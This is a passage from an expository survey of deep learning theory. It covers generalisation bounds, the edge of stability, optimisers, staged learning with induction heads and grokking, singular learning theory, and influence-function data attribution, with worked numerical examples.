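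*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how double descent can occur with longer training as well as with larger models. Adding training examples can even make a model worse if it leaves the model only just able to fit them, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. But double descent is of limited help with language models because, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear when researchers scale them up, and theory does not predict it for training that stops early.

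### Text that the model sees once

A language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, whereas image networks typically see the same pictures many times. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in its main training stage, so it could not have memorised most of them. The model also predicts each batch before training on it, so the training loss is almost a test loss on unseen text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that the gap between training and test loss is extremely small under these conditions.

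A low loss shows that a model is good at predicting text similar to its training text. People also want it to solve problems that nobody has written down before, and it is not obvious why a low loss should bring that ability. For example, a model could complete "12 × 13 =" by recalling the product or by multiplying. Both methods give a low loss on products that are common in the corpus, but only multiplying works on rare ones. Rare products hardly affect the average loss, so a model that recalls and a model that multiplies can have almost the same average loss.

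### Wilson's case that there is no great mystery

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that decades-old theory can explain double descent, the ability of models to fit random labels, and the success of models with more parameters than training examples. His main idea is a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit the data, without ruling out complicated ones.

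Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. If the data lie on a line, the fit is close to a line. If the data have a complicated structure, the fit bends to follow it, and the polynomial can even fit pure noise. Polynomials are well understood, yet this one behaves as Zhang's networks did. He also uses a Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results for partly random labels.

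The mathematical part of his case is a bound based on compression. Suppose a trained network fits in a compressed file of C bits, using a coding scheme chosen before anyone saw the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, and leaving out a small correction,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

There are few short files, so it is unlikely that one of them fits thousands of examples by luck. With 50,000 training pictures, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error below 19% on new pictures if the network compresses to 5,000 bits. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed nearly as far. Each label is one of ten equally likely options and contains 3.32 bits, so the full list takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives 107%, which guarantees nothing. A low bound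 would be wrong here, because the real error is 90%.

Unlike capacity, the compressed size distinguishes a network that has learned from one that has memorised. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and others, who used compressed size to prove that a real network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks.

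Wilson also suggests that training finds compressible solutions because, as a network gets larger, the parameter settings that fit the data and generalise come to fill far more of the space than those that fit but do not generalise. Training would then find a bad setting only through bad luck or a bias towards such settings. He points to experiments by Chiang and others (2022), who drew parameters at random until they found a setting with a low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. If random guessing works, the path that gradient descent takes cannot be essential. However, this evidence comes from problems much smaller than language modelling, because nobody could find a working language model by guessing.

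### What a compression bound leaves open

Finzi and colleagues extended these bounds to language models. In their typical example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and each parameter takes three bits to store. The bound then guarantees a loss at most about 1.8 above the training loss of around 2, whereas uniform guessing would give about 11. The training loss corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the right token, the guaranteed loss of about 3.8 to about 2%, and guessing to 0.002%. They also computed the bound for Pythia models of different sizes, and both the bound and the actual loss improved as the models got larger.

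This is a real guarantee for a large model, but it is narrow. It applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed copy of the model. It also covers only how well that copy would predict freshly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training text, not how it would do on new documents or exam questions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting tokens well in these contexts may not be enough, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss.

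They also estimated how much information a model takes in from its data by measuring the area between the falling loss curve and the final loss. A larger or slower drop in loss implies that the model absorbed more. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, so a larger model trained on proportionally more text stores less information per token, which makes the bound tighter. But the calculation takes the shape of the loss curve as given, so, as they acknowledge, it shows that the complexity is low without explaining why.

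Wilson's argument has the same gap. A compression bound can certify that a network generalises once it has been trained and compressed, but it does not predict that training will produce a compressible network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists networks' ability to learn their own internal representations as one of its distinctive features.

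### Simple by which measure?

Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection to the newer explanations, which rely on the simplicity of individual solutions. They know of no theorem that connects this simplicity to generalisation without a further assumption about the data, whether it means a small norm, a smooth function or a short description. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole set of functions, and a theorem does connect it to generalisation.

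Description length depends on the language of description, since a function that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. Counting parameters is no better. The set of functions sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, yet its capacity is infinite, because α can be made large enough for the curve to oscillate through almost any pattern of labels. The two-parameter example above also depends on how the inputs are represented, since rescaling one of them will generally lead gradient descent to a different function.

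Wilson's bound holds for any coding scheme fixed in advance, which makes it a proper theorem about an individual network. But it is only useful if some compressible network fits the data, which depends on the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) includes the same condition, that a bias lowers the expected error when it aligns with the data in some way.

Wilson's answer is that real-world data and neural networks share a bias towards low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. This is also his best explanation of transfer. Language models trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as some purpose-built models, and regularities shared by many kinds of data would explain this. But the explanation doesn't predict which abilities will transfer, and nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly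 to check it. Teney and others, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, also found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Because the bias helps in some domains and not in others, it needs a separate justification in each.

### Flat solutions

Many researchers have tried to explain generalisation by the shape of the loss surface. A solution is *flat* if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. Flatness might help because parameters that need not be exact can be stored with fewer digits, so the network compresses better and the bounds on its generalisation error improve.

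But flatness also depends on how one writes the function down. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b, when the right answer is to multiply by 1. The loss is (ab − 1)²/2, so every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. At these solutions, the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The second solution is about 50 times as sharp, yet both networks compute the same function. Wilson accepts that examples like this are easy to construct, but argues that flatness still has a real connection with generalisation, even though it is not the only factor.

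### The edge of stability

The step size limits how sharp a solution gradient descent can settle in. Suppose the loss near a minimum is cx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. The slope is cx, so with step size η one update gives

x(new) = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

With η = 0.1 and c = 5, each step multiplies the error by 0.5. At c = 15 the factor is −0.5, so x overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it. At c = 20 the factor is −1, and x jumps back and forth without getting closer. At c = 25 it is −1.5, and the error grows. In general, training is stable only if the curvature c is below 2/η.

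On a real loss surface the curvature varies from place to place, so an unstable run need not diverge. Suppose the tiny network with two parameters starts at a = 5 and b = 0.21, close to a solution with curvature 25, and η stays at 0.1. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.05 to more than 4 within 12 steps. The error then shrinks, and the run settles near a = 3.57 and b = 0.28, where the curvature is about 13. This happens because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so large errors of either sign bring a and b closer together in size, which lowers the curvature until the solution is stable.

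In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others reported that when real networks are trained by plain gradient descent on the full training set, the curvature in the steepest direction rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, list it with scaling laws as one of the simple empirical laws that a theory of deep learning could build on.

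A 2025 paper by Cohen and others averages out the oscillations and derives an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation includes a term that pushes towards lower curvature, as in the toy network, and it closely predicts the long-run course of training in the networks they tested. But it needs the network's curvature as an input and does not explain why the curvature rises.

The theory also doesn't explain which features of the data the network learns during training. Curvature is a poor guide to these features. In the toy network, the oscillation roughly halved the curvature without changing the learned function. Other networks could have the same curvature but use quite different features. To explain generalisation, the theory would have to connect movement across the loss surface to changes in what the network computes.

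### Adam, Muon and plain gradient descent

Developers of language models rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam has been the standard choice for years. It divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its slope, so parameters with small slopes move about as far as those with large ones. Muon, a newer method, works on a whole matrix of weights at a time. It splits the proposed update into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength.

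The stability limit may partly explain why such methods are faster. If the steepest direction has curvature 20, η must stay below 0.1. With η at 0.09, the error in a direction with curvature 0.02 shrinks by only 0.18% per step and takes 385 steps to halve. Rescaling the steps removes this bottleneck if the steep and shallow directions line up with the parameters or matrix directions that the optimiser treats separately.

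Language may make the problem worse because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare and contribute little to the average slope. Kunstner and others proposed in 2024 that this explains much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent on text. These explanations address why rescaling can help, but they do not yet let us predict how much a given optimiser will help with a given model and corpus. Simon and colleagues say that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

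It is even less clear whether the optimiser affects what a language model learns, not just how fast it learns. It can in simple cases, such as the earlier example that required 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1). Adam rescales the two slopes to the same size, so both parameters move equally and end at about 1.67. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but on a new input whose prediction equals w₂, the prediction is 1 for the first solution and about 1.67 for the second.

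Researchers would have to compare optimisers for language models at equal loss, because after the same number of updates the faster method has usually reached a lower loss. Its model will then seem to have learned different things when it is only further along in training. If Wilson is right that good solutions vastly outnumber bad ones, the choice of optimiser should make little difference to performance on familiar kinds of data. His argument doesn't rule out a larger difference on unfamiliar kinds.

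### One recipe, several solutions

Repeating a training run with another seed gives different parameters, but one can often find a curved path between the two trained networks along which the training loss stays close to zero. Wilson describes how this discovery, called *mode connectivity*, changed researchers' earlier picture of such solutions as separate valleys in the loss surface. The networks along the path make different predictions on some test cases.

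The loss along a straight line between two models' weights can show whether they solve a task in similar ways. Juneja and others (2023) fine-tuned a language model many times on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs scored about equally on ordinary test sentences. On sentences designed so that shared words give a misleading clue, some models relied on the shared words and others used sentence structure. The loss tended to stay low along the line between models with the same strategy, but rose between models with different strategies.

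Biderman and colleagues connect this result with the clusters of scores that Zhao and colleagues found near the thresholds of abilities, and cite Li and others (2025) for evidence that models in different clusters also differ in their internal mechanisms. So a bias towards simple solutions, whatever the right measure of simplicity, does not always lead to a single solution. The theories of generalisation described here cannot be used to distinguish Juneja's two groups. Statistical learning theory and the compression bounds for classifiers both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and the two groups performed alike on such cases.

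## What a model learns first, and why some abilities arrive suddenly

Training runs with different random seeds learn in much the same way at first, though they can end in different solutions. A language model first learns how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and later the patterns that depend on longer stretches of text. But some abilities improve abruptly during a run. These jumps occur between checkpoints of a single model, unlike emergence, which is identified by comparing models of different sizes.

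### From single words to longer phrases

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting such sequences in a corpus. A bigram model (n = 2) estimates the chance that "sugar" follows "and" by dividing the number of times "and sugar" occurs by the number of times "and" occurs. It ignores everything before "and", so it makes the same prediction after "coffee and" as after "cream and". A unigram model (n = 1) uses only how common each word is.

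*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares neural language models with n-gram models throughout training. It tests 1,418 model instances, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on over 110,000 English words in sentences that the models had not trained on. Some were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, two architectures that keep a running memory instead of using attention. In every case, the model's predictions came to resemble those of a unigram model first, then a bigram model, and so on up to 5-grams. As the resemblance to longer n-grams grew, the resemblance to short ones declined, and it declined most in the larger models.

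The order of the phases is more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on about 2 billion tokens.

The team then tried to reproduce each model's predictions from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the point where frequency mattered most, the three accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the probabilities. The share fell later, but after the first 128 updates it never dropped below half. A model that predicts from a sentence's meaning will also tend to give common phrases a high probability, so this result doesn't show that half of a finished model's ability comes from counting phrases. The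 largest models also began to do well on benchmarks in the phase when the three quantities explained less of their behaviour.

In a more direct test, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) measured the Pythia models' loss on gibberish generated to match the unigram or bigram statistics of their training corpus. The loss reached a low between updates 64 and 256, rose until about update 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the gibberish lacked, and then fell again. In the 12-billion-parameter model, late checkpoints predicted the end of a gibberish passage better than its beginning, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics from the passage itself.

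Image classifiers show a similar progression. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network on fake pictures that matched the CIFAR-10 classes only in their average pixel values and in how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 updates, it classified real pictures as well as the same network trained on real ones. With two more realistic sets of fakes, this lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 updates.

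A model can keep what it learned about bigrams after its predictions have moved beyond them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of parameters that would still produce bigram predictions when the rest of the network's weights were set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, these subnetworks worked best around update 4,000, more than 2,000 updates after the full model had most resembled a bigram model, and they were still present at the end of training. Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because the search can find passable ones even in a randomly initialised network if trained token embeddings are added to it. But removing the subnetworks from trained models badly damaged the models' predictions, even when the subnetworks made up less than 0.2% of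 the parameters.

Simple word statistics may also explain why training runs with different random seeds start out alike. Trott describes a 2025 study of the PolyPythia models by Fehlauer and others, in which the runs' predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged, and in the larger models slowly converged again. Trott speculates that all the runs first learn the same short n-grams and then generalise in slightly different ways.

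### A solvable model of learning in stages

The simplest mathematical model of staged learning is a *deep linear network*, a neural network without nonlinear functions. It multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. These matrices can always be combined into one, but training them is more complicated than training a single matrix because the weights in different layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

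Take one component of a task, where the right output is s times the input, and a network that multiplies the input by a and then by b. Training has to bring the product ab to s. The slope of the loss for a is proportional to b, and the slope for b is proportional to a. If both start close to zero, both barely move at first, but as each grows it speeds up the other. With a and b equal and very small steps, the product u = ab changes at the rate

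du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which gives an S-shaped curve: slow, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. The time to get halfway is ln(s/u₀ − 1)/2s, where u₀ is the starting value of u. The table shows two components, one four times as strong as the other, that both start from u₀ = 0.001. The last column is for a model with a single layer that starts at zero, where nothing multiplies anything else.

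| Time | Strong component learned (s = 4) | Weak component learned (s = 1) | Single layer, either component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The two-layer network finishes learning the strong component before it has learned much of the weak one. The strong component reaches its halfway point 3.3 times as fast as the weak one, slightly less than four times, because it has further to grow from the same starting value. This shortfall comes from the logarithm and shrinks as u₀ gets smaller.

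In a full deep linear network, the components are patterns in the input that vary together with patterns in the output, and s measures how strongly they vary together. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, argue that this mutual amplification between layers also explains many sudden changes in real networks. They describe an earlier experiment in which a small nonlinear network learned many separate skills, each of which was to tell whether the number of ones among certain digits was odd or even. Some skills came up in training much more often than others. A linear model calibrated on the first skill closely predicted when the network would learn the rest.

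But the researchers had given that linear model ready-made functions that computed each skill, so it could predict when the network would learn a skill but not how the network would come to compute it. A linear network on its own cannot learn to tell odd from even. The exact solution also requires uncorrelated inputs and carefully chosen starting weights, and it makes the components independent of one another, whereas many abilities of language models seem to depend on others being learned first. Simon and colleagues say that several solvable nonlinear models now exist, each capturing one part of the behaviour, but that there is still no unified framework.

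### Induction heads

One ability that depends on another is copying from earlier text. Suppose an article mentions "Zoltan Kerek" once and the name "Zoltan" comes up again a page later. The training corpus may not contain this name, so its n-grams are no help, but a human reader would guess that "Kerek" comes next. An *induction head* is an attention head that makes this guess. It works together with a head in an earlier layer, as follows (treating each name as one token):

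1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Kerek" now carries a mark for "Zoltan".
2. At the second "Zoltan", the induction head searches for positions that carry a mark for the current token, and finds "Kerek".
3. The induction head copies "Kerek" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

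In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic reported that induction heads form in a short window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as measured by the difference between their loss on the 500th token of a passage and their loss on the 50th. One-layer models showed no such sudden improvement, since no head in them can use the output of another. When the team changed the architecture to give a single layer access to the preceding token, one-layer models also improved suddenly.

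The abruptness resembles the behaviour of a and b in the linear network. Copying requires both the marks and a head that searches for them, so neither helps with copying until the other exists. The analogy is imperfect because information about the previous token also helps a model predict ordinary trigrams, which gives the first half of the mechanism a separate reason to develop. This would fit with two studies cited by Michaelov and colleagues, which found that heads of this kind appear only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training corpus.

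Olsson and her colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. Their case was strong for small attention-only models, but for larger models it rested mostly on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improved. Later work has complicated their proposal.

In-context learning does not always last. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and others trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. A model could either read the right label from examples in its context or remember it from training. In many runs, the models first learned to use the context, then gradually switched to relying on memory, even though the training loss kept falling. Ordinary text may preserve the ability better than this artificial task did, because it constantly introduces new names that a model cannot have memorised.

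Second, induction heads may not be the heads that matter most when a model picks up a task from worked examples. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with *function-vector heads*, which represent the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. They disabled each kind of head in 12 language models and found that performance with worked examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. However, many of these had started out as induction heads, so copying could still be a step toward learning tasks from examples. The two groups of researchers also measured different things that they both called in-context learning. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token of an article by using names that recur in it, without being able to infer a task from examples.

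### Grokking

The most extreme delay between learning the training examples and learning the general rule is called *grokking*. Alethea Power and others at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. Neel Nanda and others (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network saw the answers to 30% of them. By examining the trained weights, the researchers worked out how it did the sums:

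1. It turns each number into an angle. With 12 numbers instead of 113, 9 would become 270° and 5 would become 150°.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. Here 270° + 150° is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. For every possible answer, it takes the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum. The cosine is highest, at 1, for the right answer, which in this case is 2.

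With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so one circle barely distinguishes it from the right answer. The network used several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and added up the scores.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. It had been forming gradually, long before accuracy on new pairs improved, but at first the memorised answers masked it. The network was trained with *weight decay*, which steadily pushes parameters to be smaller, and accuracy jumped once this had removed the memorised answers. The sudden change in behaviour therefore came at the end of a slow change inside the network that nobody could have seen from the test score.

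Grokking may happen because weight decay eventually favours a general rule, which can fit the data with smaller parameters than a long list of memorised answers. But in 2024, Tanishq Kumar and others produced grokking in a small network without weight decay. They explained it as a transition between two training regimes, called *lazy* and *rich*.

### Fixed and changing features

In the lazy regime, a network fits its training data by making tiny changes to many parameters. Its internal features barely change from their random starting state, and only the way it combines them changes. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task.

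The size of the starting parameters strongly influences which regime a network is in. Suppose a task requires the product ab to increase by 1. If a and b both start at 10, each has to grow by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow tenfold. Simon and colleagues show the same effect in a network with 200 neurons trained to imitate a smaller one. When they scaled down the larger network's output, its neurons turned towards the directions the smaller network used. When they scaled the output up, the neurons hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

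Kumar argues that a network that groks starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training examples using its random features, which generalise badly. It develops features that suit the task only much later. If so, starting in the rich regime should remove the delay. Nam and colleagues report that Kumar's team removed it by scaling down the output of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, and of a two-layer network learning to recognise handwritten digits. They conclude that grokking is a special case of a badly chosen starting point.

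The theory of the two regimes seems right about the delay, since researchers can remove the delay without changing the task. It is less helpful on what the network learns. No one could have used it to predict that a transformer doing modular addition would use sines and cosines. The theory is also compatible with the weight decay explanation, because weight decay can help move a network out of the lazy regime.

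It is unclear whether grokking happens when developers pretrain a large language model. In its original form it hardly can, because the model has no small set of examples to memorise over thousands of passes. A 2025 study by Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou nevertheless claimed to find it in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers picked out training examples on which the loss had already settled and found that scores on related benchmarks went on rising afterwards. During that period, the routes that different examples took through the model also became more alike. (OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so these routes are easy to record.)

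This is evidence that a model keeps reorganising itself after it has fitted particular examples, but calling it grokking stretches the term. In modular addition, the old and new examples belong to exactly the same task, and the network receives no further data. OLMoE kept receiving new text, which alone could have improved its benchmark scores.

### Causes of a jump, and jumps that the loss hides

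Induction heads appear at about the same time as an ability, but the timing alone doesn't show whether one causes the other. Angelica Chen and others tested this for grammar in a 2024 study of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

In a short window during training, some of BERT's attention heads learned to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply in the same window, and the model's scores on grammar tests rose shortly afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training with an extra term in the loss that discouraged or encouraged this pattern of attention at chosen times. The model did not develop its usual grasp of grammar when they suppressed the pattern throughout training, but it ended up slightly better than normal when they suppressed it only briefly, early on.

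The first result is good evidence that BERT needed the structure to learn grammar. If the extra term had instead done harm by interfering with other useful things that attention does, suppressing the structure briefly would probably have harmed the model too. The researchers interpret the second result as competition between ways of predicting words. The grammatical pattern is easy to learn, and if it forms too early it may crowd out other useful ones. Experiments that alter the training run itself are still rare, and nobody has shown that current models, which read only from left to right, need the same structure.

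BERT's jump was visible in its loss curve. For large models the curve is usually smooth, which could mean that they learn everything gradually, or that they make many small jumps at different times. The solvable model shows how many small jumps could produce a smooth curve. If a task contains thousands of components whose strengths vary widely, the loss from each falls along its own S-shaped curve, and the total falls smoothly. Nam and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Michaud and others that scaling laws arise this way, from a great many skills, a few common and most rare.

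Kangaslahti and others searched for hidden jumps of this kind in a 2026 study that Biderman and colleagues cite. Even the loss on a single example can mix several skills, so the researchers split the change in each example's loss into parts that correspond to different directions in parameter space. They then grouped examples whose losses changed at the same times. In a small model learning to add, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as carrying a digit, and in a language model to particular kinds of text.

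With this method, nobody has to decide in advance which skills to look for. But a researcher still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common, and because the method searches many directions and groupings, it will turn up some sharp curves by chance. The addition experiment is more convincing because the skills were known beforehand.

### Singular learning theory

Another explanation of stages comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe. It builds on the fact that many different parameter settings in a neural network compute the same or nearly the same function. The theory provides a measure of how much the parameters can vary around a given solution without much changing that function. Researchers in *developmental interpretability* use this measure to find stages in training, then look for the structures that form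 in each.

Suppose two networks each have one parameter, w, and their best solution is at w = 0. Near that solution, the loss is w² in the first network and w⁴ in the second. If a loss of up to 0.0001 is acceptable, w can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first network, and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second. In general, the volume of parameter settings with a loss within ε of the best grows roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. It is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that many settings work almost equally well, so the parameters don't have to be precise.

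Now suppose that someone chooses parameters at random, in proportion to how well they explain n training examples. The weight that a region around one solution receives depends on two things. The fit contributes a factor of e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. The volume contributes a factor of about n^(−λ), because with n examples only settings within about 1/n of the best loss remain competitive. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the *free energy*,

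F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term grows much faster with n than the second, so the balance shifts as data accumulate. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100.

| Examples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
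| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,821 | simple |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 50,151 | simple, narrowly |
| 1,000,000 | 500,138 | 491,382 | complex |

The switch comes at about 104,000 examples. It is sharp, because a difference of 100 in free energy corresponds to odds of e^100 to one. This would explain why a learner keeps a simple solution for a long time and then moves abruptly to a better, more complicated one. The explanation is a version of Wilson's argument that solutions occupying more of the parameter space are easier to find, but it adds a rule for when they lose that advantage.

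In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and others applied the theory to a small language model with two layers, about 3 million parameters and no components except attention. At many checkpoints they estimated λ by letting the parameters wander randomly near their current values and recording how much the loss rose. They used the turning points in the resulting curve to divide training into stages, then checked what the model was doing in each. It learned bigrams in the first stage and longer n-grams in the second, then developed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. They computed the curve without reference to n-grams or heads, so the agreement is some evidence, which they call suggestive, that λ picks up real changes inside a model.

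The main objection to the theory is that it assumes parameters are drawn at random from all those that fit, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and may never get near the most probable region. The deep linear network also learns in stages, but there the slow growth of small weights explains them without any comparison of volumes. Either account, or both, could explain why a real model's progress pauses before a jump.

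The measurement also has weaknesses. The free-energy formula holds when the number of examples is very large and the solution is at a minimum of the loss, but a language model in mid-training is not at a minimum. The estimate of λ depends on how far and how fast the parameters can move, so it is safer to compare checkpoints than to trust any single value. In Hoogland's study, the researchers located the stages only after the run had finished. To forecast a jump with the formula, someone would need to know the loss and λ of a solution that the model has not yet found.

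## Which training data produce which abilities

Gradient descent probably wouldn't produce induction heads from text in which no phrase recurred, because copying would never lower the loss. For most abilities, the connection with the training text is much less obvious. *Data attribution* means estimating which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers either calculate these estimates from a finished model or change the data and retrain. Calculations can cover millions of documents, but only retraining shows directly what a change in the data causes.

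### Two meanings of an example's effect

Suppose a model can calculate the slope of a line, and its training data include a web page on the subject. The page's *average effect* is the difference in this ability between new models trained with the page and new models trained without it, averaged over random seeds. Its *single-run effect* is the difference it made in the run that produced this model, with the starting parameters and order of data held fixed. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two.

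The average effect of a page can differ a good deal from its effect in a single run. New models might give the right answer a probability of 0.60 on average with the page and 0.58 without it, while individual runs vary between 0.50 and 0.70. The average effect is 0.02, but the page might have raised the probability by 0.06 in one run and lowered it in another. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that nobody can attribute the variation between runs to the data, because the data were the same in all of them. They therefore fix every random choice, so that only a change in the data can change the result. Averaging single-run effects over many seeds gives the average effect, but the average isn't enough to work out the effect in any one run.

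An example's effect in a single run also depends on when the model trained on it. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards a target set by the current example. The last example accounts for 10% of the final value. Each update shrinks the contribution of earlier examples by a tenth, so an example used 20 updates before the end accounts for 1.2%, and one used 50 updates before the end for 0.05%. If the developers reshuffle 100 examples before each run, each example accounts for about 1% on average across runs.

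Later data may not always have more influence in real runs, although Biderman and colleagues treat their greater influence as a general rule. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, which makes late updates smaller. Early examples may also help decide which of several solutions a run reaches, whereas the toy model has only one solution. In the BERT experiment, briefly suppressing an attention pattern early in training was enough to change the finished model.

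### The influence function

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus. The *influence function*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning from statistics in 2017, estimates the result instead. Suppose training has found parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

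where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the new minimum, the slope of this sum is zero. Close to θ*, the slope of J is about H(θ − θ*), where H is the *Hessian*, a table of how the slope for each parameter changes when any parameter changes. Setting H(θ − θ*) + ε∇L(z) to zero gives the shift in the parameters:

θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A behaviour f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, changes by its own gradient times this shift. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of z on f is therefore

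−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient of the loss on z gives the direction and strength of z's effect on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrain. The gradient of f converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Its loss on each example is half the squared distance between θ and a target, so the best θ is the average target, and H is 1. With targets 1, 2 and 6, θ* is 3. The slope on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is 3. Removing it means setting ε to −1/3, which should lower θ by 1, to 2, but θ actually falls to 1.5. The estimate is poor because the removed example is a third of the data. If the target of 6 is instead one of 1,000 targets with an average of 3, the estimated fall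 is 0.003000, and the true fall is 0.003003.

The formula is much harder to use on large models because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian mainly from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these tables have about 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion.

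A more basic problem is that the derivation of influence functions assumes that training stopped at a minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Language models rarely meet either condition. Researchers adjust the Hessian to make it invertible, but the adjusted formula instead estimates roughly how the model would respond to extra weight on a training example z if it had to stay close to its present state. Grosse and colleagues expect such estimates to miss the formation of complex circuits. The estimates might therefore understate the influence of text that helped induction heads form early in training.

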